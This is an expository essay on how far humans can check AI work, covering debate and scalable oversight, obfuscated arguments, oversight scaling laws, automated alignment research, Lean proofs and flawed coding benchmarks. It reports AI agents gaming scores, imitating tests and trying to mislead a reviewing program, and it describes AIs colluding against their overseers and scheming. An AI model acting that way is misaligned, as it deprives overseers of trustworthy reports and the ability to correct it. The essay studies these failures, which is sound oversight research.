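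Wentworth found an exception in a common consumer product, the portable air conditioner. A one-hose model cools itself with air from the room and blows that air outdoors, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air instead. In his home experiment, described in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, two hoses worked about twice as well as one, with a large margin of error. Buyers who hold a hand in front of a one-hose model will feel cold air and may never notice the leak.

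Wentworth thought few people would buy the inefficient machine if they understood this, since a second hose costs little. Some might still prefer the simpler machine, so sales alone can't show how many buyers were mistaken. The example also partly supports his opponents, because one person with basic equipment could test for the flaw without designing a better air conditioner, although it was difficult to know what to measure.

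The problem becomes worse when an AI learns from its reviewers. In a discussion of Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter argued that rewarding research that looks promising to people also rewards research that fools them. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound proposals and 5% of the others, they accept about 58, and about 15% of those are sound. If the AI learns to make its unsound proposals more convincing, so that reviewers accept half of them while still accepting 90% of the sound ones, fewer than 2% of the accepted proposals are sound.

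Someone replied to the commenter that it was very unclear how serious this would be for alignment research. Experiments in which language models check other models' answers give some reason for concern. Across 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, researchers found that weak models' errors were easier to detect than strong models'. A checker who does well with today's AI may therefore do worse with its successors.

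### Debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. The best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for different answers, and a person decides which has won. Each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the person doesn't have to find them alone.

Suppose a judge asks two AIs for the total of eight invoices, for £14, £22, £9, £31, £17, £25, £12 and £20, but has time to look at only one invoice. An honest AI says £150 and a dishonest one says £160. The honest AI asks its opponent to break its total down.

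The dishonest AI claims £76 for the first four invoices and £84 for the last four. The honest AI disputes the £84. The dishonest AI divides that into £42 for the fifth and sixth invoices and £42 for the last two. The honest AI disputes the last two, and the dishonest AI then has to claim that they are for £12 and £30. The judge looks at the last invoice, sees £20 and rules against the dishonest AI. At each earlier stage, the judge only had to confirm that the smaller claims added up to the larger one.

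With 1,048,576 invoices, the same method would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still look at only one invoice. The method can also help with the chess advice in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, because two debaters could follow a single line of play, each choosing the moves that best support its case.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei expressed this mathematically. A judge with limited time who receives a single written proof can settle problems in NP. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

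Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, while two AI debaters saw the whole picture. The program identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The experiment was very artificial, but it showed that a judge could learn more from evidence chosen by opposing debaters than from the same amount of random evidence.

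Experiments with people gave disappointing results at first. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading arguments for and against possible answers did not help people answer questions about stories they had little time to read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people who had read a story hold longer debates in front of judges who had not read it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

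In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges who could not read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so some of the improvement came from letting the judges see important parts of the text.

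In another study that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions. Debate usually worked better than a single adviser. It also clearly improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when their only advantage was greater ability. An oracle would often have both advantages over people, and greater ability is harder for people to overcome.

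### Mistakes that nobody can point to

Debate assumes that the honest AI can find its opponent's mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater might exploit this assumption with an "obfuscated argument", in which neither side knows where the mistake is.

For example, computers can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest AI knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which without factoring the number. If the rules require it to choose one claim to dispute, it will probably choose a true one and lose.

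The judge in this example could run the quick test, but an argument about economics or the design of an AI may have no such test. An honest AI could then be right that the conclusion doesn't follow but unable to show where the reasoning failed.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

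In the example with 1,000 ranges, the estimator might give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. To win, the prover has to pick a probability that is wrong and say correctly whether it is too high or too low, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the factors are. The prover therefore no longer gains an advantage by making an argument whose mistake nobody can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the honest AI can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that tiny changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 necessary steps may fail this condition. If the steps are independent and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. At 99.99% each, it is about 90%. A judge could hardly tell 99.9% from 99.99%, so the prover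 would have to find an argument that is less sensitive to such small differences. Nobody has shown that such an argument exists for every true conclusion people care about.

Yudkowsky had a different objection to setting AIs against each other. In *AGI Ruin* he imagined an AI that wants to make staples designing a dangerous machine, and an AI that wants to make paperclips checking the design. If each can reason reliably about the other's code, the designer might promise the checker half the universe for approving it. Debate makes such a deal less attractive by rewarding only the winner, but that protects people only if the AIs care more about winning than about what they could gain by cooperating.

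### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to deceive the other. The games were a debate, a simulated war game, Mafia (a party game in which some players conceal their roles), and a game in which one model hid a security flaw in a computer program and its opponent looked for it.

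They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to compare players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 times as many points in their games. They then estimated how well people could supervise a strong AI through a chain of models, each overseeing one somewhat stronger than itself.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated that when the strongest AI was 400 points above the starting overseer in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the task with hidden security flaws and 9.4% in the war game. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows.

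Debate did much better than the other methods, but a success rate of about half would be alarming if each failure could be a disaster. The figures depend on the games and on a curve fitted to the results, so they don't predict how well people would judge real alignment research. They suggest that the advantage of checking over generating can depend heavily on the task and may disappear when the difference in ability is large.

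### Handing over alignment research

Researchers have also asked which parts of alignment research an AI could do without people having to trust its judgement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) proposed using AI to do large amounts of experimental research on how people can evaluate AI work, including tests of scalable oversight. In a talk on automating alignment, he said that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For example, an experiment that compares two ways of training a model produces numbers, while an argument about how future AIs will behave may not.

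In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that this plan could go badly wrong even if the AI never tried to deceive anyone. They imagined a series of AIs, each helping people study whether the next one is safe. Before using the next AI, people would have to combine all this research into a single judgement of how likely it was to be scheming (pursuing a hidden aim).

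People have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, to judge whether an AI would cause a disaster, because they can't test this by giving it the opportunity. They then have to decide how well this evidence applies to the AI they want to use. Bowkis and colleagues called this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear standard of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

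They gave several reasons why AI research might contain more undetected errors than human research. If people train an AI by rewarding work that convinces them, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not. For example, it might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the AI being tested. This is easy to fix, but reviewers may not think to look for it.

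Even if every individual result is right, people may combine them badly. Suppose people start out thinking an AI is equally likely to be scheming or not. They then receive ten favourable studies, each of which would always be favourable for a safe AI and would be favourable half the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if the theory is wrong, all ten would be favourable whatever the AI's aims. The chance that the AI is scheming is then about 9%.

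Bowkis and colleagues thought debate and similar methods had no good way of handling such connections, because these methods mostly break a claim into parts and then combine the parts as if that were straightforward. Dividing up the work also helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and some of the parts would themselves require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

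Their argument doesn't establish how often such errors would occur. They suggested finding out by giving AIs research problems that people have solved but the AIs have not seen. People could also test oversight methods on questions that are hard for ordinary judges but easy for experts, then use the experts' answers to check whether the methods worked.

### Research with a score

AI systems have already done well at alignment research that has a numerical measure of success. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Training a strong model this way is a small version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

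The agents worked to improve a measure called performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the right answers reaches 80%. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Researchers can calculate this because they know the right answers, but they would not have them when supervising an AI that had gone beyond human knowledge.

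*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave AI agents a broader task. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked together on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), making claims that a source doesn't support, and revealing private information. The agents searched earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose what to do next. They continued for up to 48 hours.

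For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement. The researchers then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product. Improvements of 60%, 50% and 10% give about 31%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. If one test shows no improvement, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on the others.

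Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They kept one further test for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The agents' highest-scoring methods improved the hidden test score for all ten behaviours. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations.

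These checks are much stronger than a single score. In a separate experiment, agents that tried to improve their score on only one test did not find a method that generalised. Another experiment required the agents to find unusual methods for two of the behaviours, and these methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the tests that the agents could use. In Petri, however, the unusual method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy, differences that people relying only on the original scores would have missed.

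The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven behaviours that the people worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 uncertain scores, and the highest of many such scores tends to be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

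The researchers found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a test, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of these was among the methods that the researchers reported.

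The reviewers in this experiment also ran Claude Opus 4.8. They read the agents' code before each trial, and afterwards looked for cheating in records that included the agents' written reasoning. Since similar models tend to make similar mistakes and judge each other generously, the 2.4% may leave out cheating that a different reviewer would have noticed. Chen and colleagues said their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warned that future ones might.

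They also tried a more realistic task, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Petri was no longer an independent check in this task, because the agent was working directly to improve the Petri score. The result also covered only the ten behaviours under study.

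### Whether the ten failures were chosen because people could measure them

Chen and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they chose this kind of work partly because public tests could measure success, and they contrasted it with hard-to-supervise research such as scalable oversight. They said they selected the ten behaviours because many researchers had studied them and a released AI might plausibly show them. Those criteria also favour behaviours with good tests, since researchers usually develop tests for problems they study. The experiment therefore could not have included a failure that nobody knew how to measure.

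Another version of the paper is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title with "Well-characterized" describes the evidence better, because the agents found ways to reduce failures that people had already defined, using tests that people had built and the researchers had checked. The agents did not have to decide what counts as deception or whether a test of it would still work on a much more capable AI.

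Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that audits such as Petri only approximate harmful behaviour in real use. It adds that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. People could test that with the existing scores, but it would take longer.

Failures that researchers have no test for are harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues suggested training an AI to forecast them, using the problems that appeared in earlier generations of models. Researchers could score its forecasts against failures later found in the next generation, but not against failures that nobody had noticed.

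## 2015 to 2026: How far proofs, code and research papers can be checked

People who distrusted an oracle usually regarded proofs and code as the safe things to ask it for. Christiano and Bostrom both gave mathematical proofs as an example. By 2026, AI systems were producing large quantities of proofs and code, and people could see how much they still had to check themselves after running a checking program.

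### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. A writer can skip a step by typing "sorry", but Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. If the kernel accepts a proof that has no such gaps and adds no axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

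People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they wanted, which is the specification gap again. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and somebody states this in Lean using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it returns 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a one-line proof that the balance never falls below zero, even if the bank lets customers withdraw as much as they like.

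Experts make similar mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, without the proofs. Mathematicians with experience of Lean then reviewed every statement in depth. The team next had two AI models look for errors, and checked what they reported. In 11 of the 50 statements, the models had found a mistake that the human reviewers had missed.

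In another seven cases, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem bounds a quantity by a multiple of the logarithm of a number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. Mathematicians reading the paper would assume that the author meant to exclude this case, but a Lean statement has to exclude it explicitly.

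Browning and colleagues fixed the errors before releasing the statements, and nobody had found another by October. They also mention a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of unsolved problems, whose maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements with the wrong meaning.

For these theorems, writing and checking the formal statements took much longer than proving them. Less than seven weeks after the 50 statements went onto a public leaderboard, AI developers and others had submitted proofs that Lean accepted for 40 of them. The submitters could use the published papers and as much human help as they liked, so their work was often closer to translating a known proof than discovering a new one.

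Many theorems still cannot be checked in Lean because people cannot yet state them in its language. The team sorted 207 papers into five levels by how hard the main result is to state in Lean. They stated the main result for 36 of the 40 papers at the easiest level and for none of the 74 at the two hardest, for which Lean's mathematical library often lacks the basic definitions.

### The 722 manuscripts

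On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and include claimed solutions to many famous problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

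Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's repository that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, about 50% of the results were published without full verification. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things.

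The results for the best-known problems were about the same. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 prominent families and labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the main result. For one of the 19, the Mahler conjectures, the Lean proof covered only symmetric shapes, not general ones. Xie did not run any of the Lean code, and the repository's catalogue listed the formal proofs' review status as "unchecked".

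OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. It said that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and promised to correct them quickly and keep the earlier versions public. Two months earlier, it had been more confident about a much smaller release. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it said it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

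A result can be correct even if it has no Lean proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on mathematics, described a case in which an 18-page paper could cite a deep theorem, but the formal version had to derive it from first principles because the Lean library did not contain it.

But readers can infer little about an AI's other results from those with Lean proofs. The results with Lean proofs are not a random sample, because some subjects are much easier to formalise. Errors should also be more common among the results without them, because an AI that tries to formalise all its results will fail to prove the false ones, provided it states them correctly in Lean.

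The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, mostly to repair proofs or to correct and clarify statements. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae reported that outside experts had detected the error.

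Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he suspected people would find more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

Some of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems, and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Unclear writing limits expert judgement whether or not the theorem is true, because a referee has to follow an argument to find an error in it.

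People can ask another AI to check a proof, but they then depend on its ability to find errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on leading language models. It found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the proofs were revised.

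In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis, and OpenAI's coding model Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. The reviewers that missed this second error all came from OpenAI, which also developed GPT-6 Pro, and Goel and colleagues found that models tend to judge similar models generously. That may not explain the missed error, since a tool designed to find errors might do better than a general model from any developer.

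### A checked theorem with an unchecked proof

A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without showing that the written proof is right. For example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

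Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues explain how this happens when an AI's only aim is to produce a proof that Lean accepts:

1. People supply a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof.
2. The AI writes a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide.
3. If Lean rejects it, the AI revises it and tries again.
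4. The AI stops when Lean accepts a proof.

No step compares the reasoning in the two proofs. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

They found similar differences in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI published a long written proof that a flow can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. At one point, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, which measure how sharply another function varies. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it establishes less than the paper claims. At another point, the two versions prove different bounds by different methods.

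Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that the written proof was wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thought the Lean code represented a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound elsewhere is relying on something that Lean never checked.

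Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, even harder than deciding whether a program will halt, which no computer can do in every case. This rules out a single method that works for every text, but people can still compare one paper with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found the differences this way, by having ChatGPT look for mismatches and then checking these by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

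OpenAI changed its approach for three more results it announced on 26 October. One was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, and three specialists agreed to study them, according to Inc. Russia. Two of the specialists helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are well placed to judge whether the formal statement contradicts it.

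Another result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, everyone else has to take the claim on trust.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Such a test shows only what the code does on those inputs. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing it on any of those years would reveal no fault. But it will be wrong for 2100, which is not a leap year.

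Programmers can prove that code meets a formal specification. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The researchers had to assume that the hardware worked correctly. Most software has no formal specification, so people rely on tests.

OpenAI's audits of two popular measures of AI coding show how unreliable tests can be. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI reads a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it, and a program then runs the project's tests to check the fix. Software engineers had already screened the problems to remove unfair ones.

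In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed to solve. It concluded that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that could reject a correct patch. Most of the flawed tests required details that the problem description did not mention. In one case, a patch that fixed the problem would fail unless it used a particular function name.

These errors made models look worse than they were. OpenAI audited problems that models had failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original solution can supply the required name, so passing an unfair test may reflect memorization rather than skill.

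SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder and more reliable replacement. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. That figure alone does not show whether scores were too low or too high, because a broken task's tests may reject good work or accept bad work.

Lenient tests are the greater danger for anyone using code from an untrusted AI, since rejecting a good patch only wastes time. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu looked for wrong patches that tests had accepted. They generated extra tests to compare passing patches with fixes written by human developers, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input. Some of the differences were harmless, but the researchers inspected a sample of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6%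 to be certainly wrong.

A patch can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the patches that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Common faults included missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain.

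METR followed this in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches from several generations of AI models, applying standards that the tests did not cover. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human patches. The models could not revise their patches in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would, so many of the rejected patches might have been acceptable after another round. The models were also older than those in use by late 2026.

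### More work than reviewers can read

AI has made work much easier to produce than to review carefully, a problem that He and colleagues (July 2026) named in the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Suppose a maintainer receives 40 patches a week and spends 30 minutes on each, for a total of 20 hours. If AI agents raise the number to 200, the same care would take 100 hours. To stay within 20 hours, the maintainer can leave most of the patches unread, spend six minutes on each, or rely on the tests, whose limits the careful reviews had revealed.

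Mathematicians faced the same difficulty with OpenAI's release. A referee who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years, and Xie notes that some run to 170 or 200 pages. Lean removes much of this work where a formal proof exists. People have to choose which of the other manuscripts to read, and they will probably choose those on famous problems. An error in an obscure manuscript could therefore last for years and spread to later work that relies on it.

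The shortage of time that Sotala and Yampolskiy warned about in 2013 gets much worse when an AI adviser can produce hundreds of answers a day.

### When the original authors judged the research

Many research questions have no proof or test that settles them. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) studied such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The people who wrote the papers then judged the results.

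The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both pieces of research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. Running experiments successfully was not enough, because the agents also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant. A program that checked only whether the code ran would have accepted the work that the authors rejected.

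Two papers are too few to show how often AI research fails. The judges might also have favored their own approach over a reasonable alternative, a risk whenever researchers assess a rival answer to their own question. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that experts will accept any AI work that looks competent.

It is weaker evidence that experts could judge an oracle's answers. The authors had already spent a long time on the same questions, and knew which methods worked and which results to expect. They could judge the agents' work partly by comparing it with an answer they had reached themselves. People would consult an oracle about questions that nobody had answered, so its reviewers would have no such answer to compare with.

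The agents were also worse than the authors at the task. An expert can often spot a beginner's mistake at once, but may miss a mistake by someone who knows the subject far better. The debate experiments put judges at a disadvantage by hiding a text from them, but the authors in this study had no such disadvantage. Researchers could ask people with less experience to judge the same work and see how often they agreed with the authors. If agreement fell quickly as experience fell, that would suggest that experts would also struggle to judge work beyond their own ability.

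### From mechanical check to judgement

These cases fit better on a scale than in two groups of checkable and uncheckable answers. Each case's place on the scale depends on how much a program can settle and how much it leaves to people.

| Work | What a program can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The prime factors of a number | Whether the factors are right | Whether anyone should have them |
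| A theorem with a Lean proof | Whether the formal statement follows from the rules | Whether that statement says what they meant |
| A written proof without a Lean version | Some of the calculations | Whether each step follows |
| A software patch with tests | How it behaves in the tested cases | Other cases, and whether the project should adopt it |
| A paper on an open research question | Whether the code runs and gives the reported figures | Whether the experiments answer the question |
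| A plan for an economy | The arithmetic | Nearly everything else |

The order is rough. Mathematicians can agree completely about whether a short written proof is correct, and a small patch with thorough tests may need hardly any human judgement. The protein that Yudkowsky thought people would have to take on faith belongs somewhere near the patch in the order, because a laboratory can test it for many effects but not all.

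People can also make some work easier to check with extra effort. Mathematicians can write the missing definitions for Lean, and programmers can add tests or prove that a critical part of the code meets a specification. For an economic plan, people would first have to agree on what counts as success.

People are probably most likely to be overconfident about the middle of the scale. Lean checks only a formal statement, and a patch's tests may cover only a few hundred inputs. But when the proof is accepted or the tests pass, it is easy to think that the whole paper has been checked or that the patch is good. People don't make this mistake with an economic plan, because they know that checking its arithmetic doesn't show that the plan is good.
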